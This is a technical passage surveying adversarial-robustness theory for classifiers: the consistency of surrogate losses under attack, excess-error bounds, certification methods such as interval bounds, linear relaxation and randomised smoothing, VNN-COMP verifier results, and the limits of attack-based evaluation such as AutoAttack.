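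Capping a loss in this way does not give it order agreement. For example, $1 - p_y$ never exceeds 1, but it ranks outputs exactly as cross-entropy does, so an attacker who maximises it makes the same mistakes. The bound on errors does change. Since $1 - p_y$ is at least ½ on every error, the adversarial error is at most twice the average worst-case value of this loss. In the example with 10% errors, this bound is 35%, compared with 45% from cross-entropy.

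## When minimising worst-case loss also minimises adversarial error

Domination turns a worst-case loss into a limit on adversarial error, but the limit can be far too high even for the best possible model. Frank's 2025 paper contains an example with two groups of inputs, too far apart for the attacker to confuse. In one group 75% of the labels are +1, and in the other 25% are. The best classifier is wrong on 25% of inputs, but the lowest possible average logistic loss is about 0.56, and dividing that by ln 2 gives an error limit of 81%.

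Adversarial consistency instead compares the loss and the error with their own minimum values, whatever those are.

### Calibration and consistency

Most of the theory covers two classes and margin-based losses $\varphi(yf(x))$ that are continuous, never increase with the margin and fall to 0 as it grows. Write $R(f)$ for the average worst-case loss of a score function $f$, $e(f)$ for its adversarial error, and $R^*$ and $e^*$ for the lowest values that any measurable function can approach. The loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution of inputs and labels if, for every sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

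$$R(f_n) \to R^* \quad\text{implies}\quad e(f_n) \to e^*$$

It is simply called adversarially consistent if this holds for every distribution. The definition uses sequences because training produces a sequence of models and because a minimiser may not exist.

Calibration applies the same requirement to one input at a time. For an input $x$ whose label is +1 with probability $\eta$, the expected worst-case loss is the average of the worst-case losses for the two labels, weighted by $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$. The loss is calibrated if functions that nearly minimise this average also nearly minimise the chance of an error at $x$.

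Without an attacker, the two properties are equivalent, because the loss at $x$ depends only on $f(x)$, and a defender who can use any function can choose $f(x)$ separately for each input. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss has both properties exactly when its slope at zero is negative, as with the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

With an attacker, the loss at $x$ depends on the scores throughout its attack set, which overlaps with the attack sets of nearby inputs. A score that lowers the loss at one input may raise it at a nearby one, so the defender can no longer minimise the loss one input at a time.

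### A test at score zero

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a simple test settles the matter. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(-a) \;<\; \varphi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two possible labels are equally likely. The right side is the loss from giving that input a score of zero. A loss therefore satisfies the condition if a nonzero score, which commits to an answer, can give a lower average loss on such an input than a score of zero.

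No convex loss passes this test, because convexity makes the average of $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(-a)$ at least $\varphi(0)$. The ρ-margin loss, which is clipped at 1 for wrong answers, passes. At a score of ρ, it is 0 for one label and 1 for the other, so the average is ½, while $\varphi(0)$ is 1.

| Loss | Lowest average on a coin toss | Loss at score zero | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
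| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{a})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, $1/(1 + e^{a-1})$ | 0.5 | 0.73 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid fails even though it is not convex, because its values at any score and at the negative of that score average ½. Shifting it right raises its value at zero without changing its limits at either end.

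### Two classes in the same place

The standard counterexample for convex losses spreads the inputs of each class evenly over the same ball. In one dimension, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, each is equally likely to belong to either class, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, and one that always gives the same answer achieves that.

Now let $f_n$ be $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/n$. The attacker can move every class +1 input to the centre, where the model predicts −1. The model already predicts +1 for every class −1 input except one exactly at the centre, which the attacker can move slightly. The adversarial error is therefore 100% for every $n$.

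The worst-case loss is $\varphi(-1/n)$ on every input. For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at $n = 10$ and 0.698 at $n = 100$, and it approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the lowest possible value for this distribution. A defender who watched only the loss would see it converge to its minimum while the model failed on every input. The ρ-margin loss of the same functions stays at 1, twice its minimum of ½.

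The straight line $f_n(x) = x/n$ works just as well as this example, which looks contrived because of the isolated point at its centre. With the line, nearly every input can reach both positive and negative scores, and all the scores shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

Both sequences converge to the function that is zero everywhere. Frank and Niles-Weed treat a score of zero as the answer "−1", so the zero function has the lowest possible error and logistic loss. The definition therefore has to cover sequences, because checking only functions that attain the minimum loss would miss the problem.

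### Why clipping works

For the ρ-margin loss, a short argument gives more than consistency. Take any classifier and give it the score ρ where it answers "+1" and −ρ where it answers "−1". Its loss is then 0 on every right answer and 1 on every wrong one, so its worst-case loss equals its adversarial error. The lowest possible loss is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error. It is no lower either, because the ρ-margin loss of any function is at least 1 wherever an attack succeeds. The two minimum values are equal, and so

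$$e(f) - e^* \;\le\; R(f) - R^*$$

Frank and Niles-Weed proved this inequality using minimax duality. It implies that, even when no model is perfect, a model within 0.01 of the lowest possible clipped loss is also within one percentage point of the lowest possible adversarial error.

For the other losses that pass the test, the proof replaces the data with an optimally attacked version, which exists by the minimax theorems. Along any sequence that minimises the worst-case loss, the ordinary loss on this attacked data must also approach its minimum. If the loss passes the test, scores close to zero give a loss at least a fixed amount above that of the best score, however the labels are divided. The share of attacked inputs with such scores must therefore approach zero. The other scores are far enough from zero that any extra errors an attacker causes by changing the answer would also raise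 the loss noticeably. Convex losses lack this fixed gap, because a score of zero is already optimal for an input with evenly divided labels.

### A disputed question

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) began this line of work with *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They studied linear models $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a weight vector of length 1. An attacker who can move inputs by a straight-line distance of γ can cause an error exactly when $yf(x) \le \gamma$, so adversarial error is ordinary error with the threshold moved from 0 to γ. The paper proved that no convex loss is calibrated for these models, and proposed nonconvex losses that are.

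In one illustration, they fitted one linear classifier with a shifted hinge loss and another with a shifted ramp loss, which levels off for bad errors. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points lay within the attack radius of the boundary, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss.

The published paper also stated that calibration implies consistency, which Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. The one-weight model used earlier against the margin-loss theorem illustrates how a loss can be calibrated but not consistent.

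With ρ = 1, the ρ-margin loss is calibrated for models of this form because, for any single input and either answer, some allowed model gives that answer with a margin of 1. But no single model classifies both groups of inputs correctly with that margin. Minimising the average loss therefore produces a model that misclassifies the rarer class, even though another allowed model makes no errors.

Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. They also corrected their definition of calibration, and their main results survived with minor changes.

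Awasthi and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that without assumptions about the distribution, "no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting". This cannot be true of worst-case losses when the defender may use any measurable function, because the ρ-margin loss is continuous and the argument above covers every distribution. The claim is more plausible for the restricted classes they study, such as linear models and small networks, where even the ρ-margin loss fails in the one-weight example.

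Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, objected to both earlier papers. They thought it premature to study restricted classes and disputed the treatment of ties. If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, every convex loss is inconsistent even without an attacker. On a single input with evenly divided labels, a score of zero minimises the loss but has an error of 100%, while any nonzero score has an error of 50%. The objection about ties is sound, but the negative result for convex losses under attack does not depend on how ties are treated, because the functions $1/n$ and $-1/n$ in the counterexample never produce one.

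Meunier and colleagues showed that a loss can be calibrated against attacks only if a score of zero does not minimise the expected loss when both labels are equally likely. They conjectured that shifted losses such as the shifted sigmoid are also consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed proved this a year later.

Their test is the same condition that Meunier and colleagues had found necessary for calibration. Therefore, for the losses both papers cover, calibration implies consistency when the defender can use any measurable function. The statement Bao and colleagues withdrew is true in that setting but false for restricted classes like the one they studied.

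### Data on which convex losses are safe

A loss that fails the test may still be consistent for a defender's particular data. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, found that for a distribution with a density, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. A distribution has a density when no set of zero volume, such as a single point, has positive probability.

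"Essentially" allows for differences that don't matter. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier that matches both of them wherever they agree is also a best classifier. In the ball example, "always +1" and "always −1" are both best but never agree, so they would count as the same only if every classifier were best. Most are not, so the best classifier is not essentially unique.

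The condition is easy to check for normally distributed classes. Suppose the brightness of dark squares is centred on 100 and that of light squares on 120, with the same spread and equal frequency. If the attacker can shift brightness by up to 8, the best classifier is unique, so the logistic loss is consistent. If the attacker can shift it by up to 12, which is more than half the distance between the centres, always answering "dark" and always answering "light" are both optimal, so the loss is not consistent. When two normal distributions have the same centre and different spreads, the best classifier is unique for every attack radius.

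In the example with equal spreads, the logistic loss becomes unreliable only once the attacker is so strong that no classifier can beat a constant answer. This failure can still matter when a larger data set contains a small cluster of this kind. If 10% of all inputs belong to such a cluster, far from the rest, the best classifier gets half of the cluster wrong. A model whose logistic loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum can get the whole cluster wrong, which makes its overall error five percentage points higher than the best classifier's.

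For some distributions, the best classifier is also unique without an attacker but not unique under an attack of any size, however small. Frank lists the general question of when the best classifier is unique as an open problem.

### What an excess loss of 0.01 allows

Consistency describes a limit, but a defender stops training somewhere short of it. Frank's 2025 paper bounds the excess error $e(f) - e^*$ in terms of the excess loss $R(f) - R^*$. The main bound depends on how ambiguous the labels are after an optimal attack. Let $\eta^*(x)$ be the probability of label +1 at $x$ in the optimally attacked data, and suppose that it always differs from ½ by at least α. Then

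$$e(f) - e^* \;\le\; \frac{3 + \sqrt{5}}{2} \cdot \frac{R(f) - R^*}{\varphi(0) - C(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha)}$$

where $C(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss on an input whose label is +1 with probability η. The bound requires the denominator to be positive. For losses that pass the test at zero, this is already true at α = 0, so the bound applies to all data. Convex losses need a positive α.

For the ρ-margin loss with α = 0, the denominator is 1 − ½ = ½ and the first factor is about 2.62, so the excess error is at most 5.24 times the excess loss. For the logistic loss in the opening example, α = ¼ and the denominator is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, so the multiplier is 20.

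If some function achieves zero adversarial error, the bound is the excess loss divided by $\varphi(0)$. This follows from domination, since the lowest possible loss is then zero. Such a function exists whenever the two classes are more than twice the attack radius apart.

| Loss and data | Multiplier | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin, any data, general bound | 5.24 | 0.052 |
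| ρ-margin, any data, sharper bound | 1 | 0.010 |
| Logistic, labels divided 75 to 25 after the attack | 20.0 | 0.200 |
| Logistic, zero adversarial error achievable | 1.44 | 0.014 |

In the opening example, a model whose logistic loss is 0.01 above the minimum therefore has an adversarial error of at most 45%, compared with the 83% that domination allows. The true worst case may be much lower. Suppose the model's scores alternate rapidly between tiny positive and negative values on 7.6% of the inputs and are optimal elsewhere. If the attack radius is small, this raises the loss by about 0.01. The error on those inputs rises from 25% to 100%, which adds 5.7 percentage points to the overall error, compared with the 20 that the bound allows. Frank notes that the constant in the bound may not be the best possible.

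As the labels become more evenly divided, the multiplier for the logistic loss grows without limit. If they are divided 55 to 45 after the attack, it is about 520, and an excess loss of 0.01 no longer rules out any amount of adversarial error. The division must be measured after the attack because an attacker can move inputs with clear but different labels to the same point. Frank describes data that are unambiguous enough before the attack but have no unique best classifier under it.

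Another bound covers convex losses whenever the best classifier is essentially unique, even if some attacked inputs have almost evenly divided labels. It proves that the excess error goes to zero, but it is too loose for practical use. Even for the most favourable data, the bound falls below 100% only when the excess logistic loss is less than a millionth or the excess hinge loss is less than about 0.002.

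### Models that cannot be any function

In all these results, $R^*$ and $e^*$ are minimums over every measurable function, including functions that no network of a given size could compute. The bounds hold for any network, since a network is also a function. But after training, a network with a fixed architecture may still have a loss far above $R^*$, and the defender usually doesn't know $R^*$. If zero adversarial error is possible on the data, however, $R^*$ is zero and the excess loss equals the loss.

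Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, instead compares models with the best in their own class. Suppose the class contains the zero function and can label some input either way with no successful attack. Then, for convex losses, any bound on the excess error that depends only on the excess loss and holds for all distributions must allow an excess error of at least 50 percentage points, even when the excess loss is zero. The same is true of the unshifted sigmoid loss.

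A classifier can nearly minimise worst-case convex loss and still have an adversarial error of 100%. Take a single input $x_0$ whose label is equally likely to be positive or negative, and let $f(x) = w(x - x_0)$ with a tiny positive slope $w$. The attacker can give $f$ the wrong sign by moving the input to one side of $x_0$, so the error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant answer. As $w$ shrinks, the convex loss approaches its minimum. Even linear models with an intercept include such functions.

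For the ρ-margin loss, Zhong proves a positive result. Let the linear models have an intercept of at most $B$ in absolute value, and let $R^*$ and $e^*$ now stand for the lowest values within the class. Then

$$e(f) - e^* \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\min(B, \rho)}\,\big(R(f) - R^* + G\big)$$

The extra term $G$, the minimisability gap, is the difference between $R^*$ and the average loss achievable if each input could have its own model from the class. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), the same bound holds with $B$ replaced by $\Lambda B$. Here $\Lambda$ limits the total size of the output weights and $B$ limits the hidden units' intercepts.

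In the one-weight example, the bound is exact. With ρ = 1, each input could have a loss of 0 under its own model, but the best single model has a loss of 0.1, so $G$ is 0.1. The bound therefore limits the excess error of the model that minimises the loss to 10%, and its actual excess error is 10%. With ρ = 0.4, $G$ and the excess error are both zero.

Convex losses can also have useful bounds in restricted classes if the labels are clear enough. Suppose the probability of label +1 always differs from ½ by at least β in the original data. For the hinge loss and linear models with $B$ of at least 1, Zhong's bound is

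$$e(f) - e^* \;\le\; \frac{1 + 2\beta}{4\beta}\,\big(R(f) - R^* + G\big)$$

With labels divided 75 to 25 and no gap, an excess hinge loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.015. The condition concerns the data before the attack, so it is easier to check than the condition in Frank's bound, but the bound is useful only when $G$ is small. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with label −1, the other half are at 1 with label +1, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. Each input determines its label, so β is ½ and the multiplier is 1. Each input could have a hinge loss of 0 under its own model, but the attacker can move both groups to the same point, so no single model can achieve a loss below 1. The gap is therefore 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

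### More than two classes

The bounds of Frank and of Frank and Niles-Weed are for two classes, but two of the arguments carry over directly to more. With more classes, minimising worst-case cross-entropy still need not minimise adversarial error. When an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, a model can give all the other classes very low scores and keep the scores of these two nearly equal, so that small changes to the input switch which is higher. The worst-case loss then approaches its minimum of ln 2, while the attacker causes an error every time.

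Clipping also still works. If $M$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss, the clipped loss $\min(1, \max(0, 1 + M/\rho))$ is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right answer with a lead of at least $\rho$. Any classifier can be given scores that make this loss equal to its error, so if the defender can use any measurable scores, the excess error is again at most the excess loss.

The unclipped multi-class hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 + M)$, has both domination and order agreement, but with three or more classes it is not consistent even without an attacker. Suppose the three possible labels of an input have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the model puts the likeliest class ahead by a margin $m$ of at most 1, the average loss is

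$$0.4\,(1 - m) + 0.6\,(1 + m) = 1 + 0.2m$$

The loss is lowest when all three classes tie. A model that scores the second class slightly above the others can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss while having an error of 70% instead of 60%. Zhong shows that, in general, no useful bound exists for losses of this form built on a convex function such as the hinge.

Zhong gives bounds for the adversarial setting that apply to restricted classes of models and cover three families of multi-class losses. One family uses the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score, another sums a loss over the incorrect classes, and the third requires the scores to sum to zero. Zhong also derives smooth losses for adversarial training from a family that includes cross-entropy. In the thesis's experiments, networks trained with these losses were more accurate than networks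 trained with TRADES in every setting tested, both on ordinary images and under AutoAttack.

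## Attacks that were found and attacks that exist

Every error bound so far uses the true maximum loss over the attack set. An attack algorithm returns one member of that set, whose loss may be well below the maximum. For example, an average cross-entropy of 0.03 under one attack does not limit the adversarial error to 4.3%, because a better attack might raise the loss much further.

### A limit from above and a limit from below

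A thorough test sorts inputs into three groups. On some inputs, an attack fools the model or the model is wrong to begin with. On others, the defender has a certificate, which is a proof that no member of the attack set changes the model's right answer. The remaining inputs are undecided. The share of certified inputs is the certified accuracy, and the share that no attack has broken is the accuracy under attack, so

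$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Better attacks lower the right side and better proof methods raise the left side, while the number in the middle stays the same.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports upper and lower limits on a network's adversarial accuracy on 200 CIFAR-10 images. With perturbations of up to 1/255, the network kept 51% accuracy under the PGD attack, and the best proof method certified 50%, which leaves two images undecided. With perturbations of up to 2/255, both figures were 39.5%, so that is the exact adversarial accuracy on those images.

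The limits can also be far apart. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and an attack set of 8/255. They trained one network on attacked pictures and the other to be easy to certify. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Network | Ordinary | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
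|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Trained for certification | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture and certified none of the first ten it tried on the adversarially trained network, so that network's adversarial accuracy may be close to 42% or far lower. The other network's adversarial accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%. A defender who needs a guarantee has to choose the other network, although it is 20 points less accurate on ordinary pictures and may be less robust.

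### When a failed attack proves something

A search that finds no successful attack proves that none exists in the attack set if it tried every member of that set. If brightness takes only whole values, an attacker who can shift the grey square by up to 8 in either direction has 17 options, and a defender can test them all.

A failed search also proves that no error exists if the defender knows how far the search can fall short of the maximum. Suppose a search always gets within $g$ of the highest Carlini-Wagner loss. If the loss it finds is below $-g$, the maximum is below zero, so there is no error to find.

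For example, suppose the brightness of the grey square can take any value, and the defender tests only 132, 136, 140, 144 and 148. The model's loss changes by 1/8 per level of brightness, and every allowed brightness is at most 2 levels from a tested one. The highest loss found is −0.5, at brightness 132, so the maximum loss is at most −0.5 + 2 × 1/8 = −0.25, and the square is safe.

Pictures have far too many colour values for a grid search. Gradient attacks do not need a grid, but they can stop at a local maximum, and nobody can say in advance how far that is below the true maximum.

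### Why exact search is hard

A short reduction from 3-SAT shows that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

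Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. One way to build such a network is as follows. Each variable becomes an input that starts at ½, and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the penalty

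$$\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also gets a penalty

$$\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$$

which is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The score of the right class is always 1, and the score of the wrong class is 1 minus the sum of all the penalties.

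The wrong class can therefore tie with the right one but never beat it, and it ties only when every penalty is zero. The penalties are all zero exactly when the inputs form an assignment that satisfies the formula. If ties count as errors, the attack set contains an error if and only if the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether the attack set contains an error, for every network, would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

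The construction shows that some networks are hard to check, but others are easy. A ReLU unit is linear wherever its input keeps the same sign. If no unit's input changes sign within the attack set, the network is linear there and the maximum is simple to compute. If $n$ units have inputs that can change sign, there are up to $2^n$ linear pieces to examine.

A certificate avoids the search for the exact maximum of the Carlini-Wagner loss, because any upper bound below zero is enough.

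### Certifying a small network

Consider a network with one input $x$, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move to anywhere between −1 and 1. The score of the right class is $1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the score of the wrong class is $\text{ReLU}(x + ½)$. The lead of the right class, which is the Carlini-Wagner loss with its sign flipped, is

$$1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x + \tfrac{1}{2})$$

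The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before it. Here the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1.5. The right score is therefore at least 1 and the wrong score at most 1.5, so the lead is at least −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it does not rule out an error. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest right score, which requires $x$ to be 0 or less, with the highest wrong score, which requires $x$ to be 1.

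Linear relaxation keeps track of how both units depend on $x$. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on the safe side of it. For the second unit, the safe side is above, and the line through its two end points gives

$$\text{ReLU}(x + \tfrac{1}{2}) \le 0.75x + 0.75$$

For the first unit, the safe side is below. Any line $ax$ with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the verifier can choose the slope. With a slope of 3/8, the lead is at least

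$$1 + 0.75x - (0.75x + 0.75) = 0.25$$

This is positive, so the network is certified on the whole attack set.

Splitting the problem at $x = 0$ gives the exact answer. When $x$ is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.5. When $x$ is positive, both units are linear and the lead is $x + 0.5$, which is also at least 0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, reached at $x = 0$, so the attacker cannot do better than leaving the input unchanged.

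α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Melis and colleagues used, works on the same principles. It improves the slopes by gradient ascent and splits ReLU units into cases, adding each case's condition to the bounds. Verifiers of this kind keep splitting until they have proved every case or found an error. With enough time they settle any ReLU network, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Developers can make a network easier to certify by training it for that purpose. Melis and colleagues combine the loss on attacked pictures with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which they compute by interval bound propagation. Intervals give looser bounds than linear relaxations, but networks trained with intervals have usually reached higher certified accuracy. One explanation Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter relaxations make the training loss harder to minimise.

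### What verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. In each, a tool had to determine whether a given network has some property for every input in a given set. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The table shows the top four tools and a deliberately simple one called SuperSimple.

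| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

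SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Simple attacks found most of the known errors in these problems, but most proofs needed more elaborate methods. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

The competition also included hard problems from networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. On one CIFAR-10 network with an attack set of 8/255, the verifier certified 35.49% of the pictures and ran out of time on 1.34%. If it settled all the others, the adversarial accuracy on these pictures is between 35.49% and 36.83%. On a wider network with an attack set of 2/255, it certified 60.28% and ran out of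 time on 14.33%, so its results alone leave the adversarial accuracy uncertain by more than 14 points.

Verifiers can have bugs. The 3-SAT problems help expose them because the organisers know the right answers in advance. Another set of problems contains hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, which catches tools that wrongly claim a proof after an attack fails. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply proofs that other programs can check.

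Many verifiers' proofs are for exact arithmetic, but computers round each step of a calculation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could produce an error on one machine and not on another. A certificate with a very small lead may therefore not hold for the model as it runs on the defender's machine.

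### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing certifies a modified model instead of the original network. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, and answers with the class that the original network is most likely to give. Suppose this class has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above ½. Then the smoothed model gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

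$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

The proof treats the network as a black box. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $d$. The network labels some region of the input space with the top class, and this region contains at least a share $p$ of the original cloud. Among all such regions, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the movement. Even in that case, the top class keeps a probability of

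$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above ½ as long as $d$ is less than $R$. In the example, an attacker who moves the input by 0.4 can lower the probability from 90% to no less than 68%, so the answer does not change.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture to pick the likely top class and another 10,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. If this limit is below ½, the model abstains. Each limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so on a test set of 10,000 pictures, the expected number of wrong limits is at most ten.

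The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With the paper's σ of 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.80.

Smoothing can certify networks that are too large or complicated for relaxations, and with other kinds of noise it also works for text. But the Gaussian certificate covers L2 distance. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74, while an L2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 2.9/255 per value.

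A network with a certificate for one set of attacks can still fail against another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a network with a certified accuracy of 42.5% for L2 distances up to 108/255, or about 0.42. Its accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255 is 21.0%.

### Defences that stopped the search

Defenders have often wrongly concluded that a model was robust because attacks failed to find its errors. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that many recently published defences had made gradients useless to attackers without removing the errors.

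The grey square shows how this can happen. Suppose a defender rounds the brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model scores it. The square's brightness of 140 becomes 144, and the model classifies it as "light" with a score of 2. A small change in brightness doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. A gradient attack therefore stays at 140 and finds no misclassification.

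An adaptive attacker knows about the rounding and ignores it when computing the gradient. This attacker darkens the square by 8, to 132, which the model rounds to 128. The two classes then tie, which counts as an error. The original model made no errors within this attack set, so the defence made the model less robust while making it look safer.

Carlini and colleagues recommend simple checks that can reveal the problem. An attack with no distance limit should succeed on every input, and attacks should succeed more often as the attack set grows. The gradient attack in the example would fail the first check because it never moves.

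Defenders then began to test against adaptive attacks of their own, but these attacks were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke a newer group of defences, most of which had been tested this way. Designing a good adaptive attack takes skill and effort, and a defence's builders have little reason to try as hard as an attacker.

Randomness can hide errors the same way rounding does. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that randomness can obstruct an attacker's optimisation without making the model robust, so they recommend pairing attacks on randomised defences with certificates.

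### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in response to weak testing. It runs the same four attacks on every network, with no tuning by the defender. Two follow gradients, one of the cross-entropy loss and the other of a scaled difference of scores. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless. An image counts toward the network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

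AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, which makes results comparable, but it does not adapt to the defence being tested. A defence can withstand all four and still have errors that an attack designed for it would find. Xie and colleagues found that AutoAttack misses some errors even on ordinary networks.

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 with an attack set of 8/255. Their average accuracy under attack is 53.44%, and the best network, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 75.28%. Two of the paper's chart captions contradict this by putting the top of the range at 64%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* names a different network, with the same architecture, as the leader.

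Amini and colleagues' network correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. The 98 networks average 12 points below that classifier.

Certified accuracy on the same task is much lower. The highest figure in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from SortNet, which *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced. Their own result, 35.84%, is the highest for a ReLU network, but only about half a point above plain interval training.

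SortNet needs no relaxation because its design limits how fast its scores can change. If the attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, every score changes by at most 8/255. The right class's lead over any other class can therefore shrink by at most 16/255, so any picture on which it leads by more than that is certified. SortNet's accuracy under attack is 41.50%, so its adversarial accuracy is known to within about one point. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this attack set.

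The 75.28% figure is an upper limit on one network's adversarial accuracy, and the 40.39% figure is a lower limit on a different network's, so the gap between them does not measure how much the attacks miss. RobustBench's records give no lower limit for the first network, so its adversarial accuracy could be close to 75% or well below it.

### From test inputs to new inputs

Certificates and attacks concern particular test inputs, while a defender usually wants to know how the model will do on new ones. If the model was fixed before testing and the test inputs are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, Hoeffding's inequality provides the link. For $n$ test inputs, the chance that a measured share differs from the true share by $t$ or more is at most

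$$2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting this to 5% gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$. For 1,000 inputs, $t$ is 4.3 percentage points, and for 10,000 it is 1.4 points. $t$ does not depend on the model's size or structure.

This margin adds to the uncertainty from the gap between certificates and attacks. Melis and colleagues certified 35.84% of 10,000 pictures and found no successful attack on 36.69%. With 95% confidence, the network's adversarial accuracy on new pictures is therefore between 34.5% and 38.0%, provided nobody used the test pictures to choose the network. A larger test sample would shrink the margin of 1.4 points on each side, but only better attacks or proofs could narrow the gap between 35.84% and 36.69%.

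If the defender tests many models and keeps the one with the best score, the margin has to cover all of them. With 98 networks and 10,000 test pictures, it grows from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This still assumes that nobody used the test pictures during training or design, which is hard to verify for a test set as widely used as CIFAR-10's.

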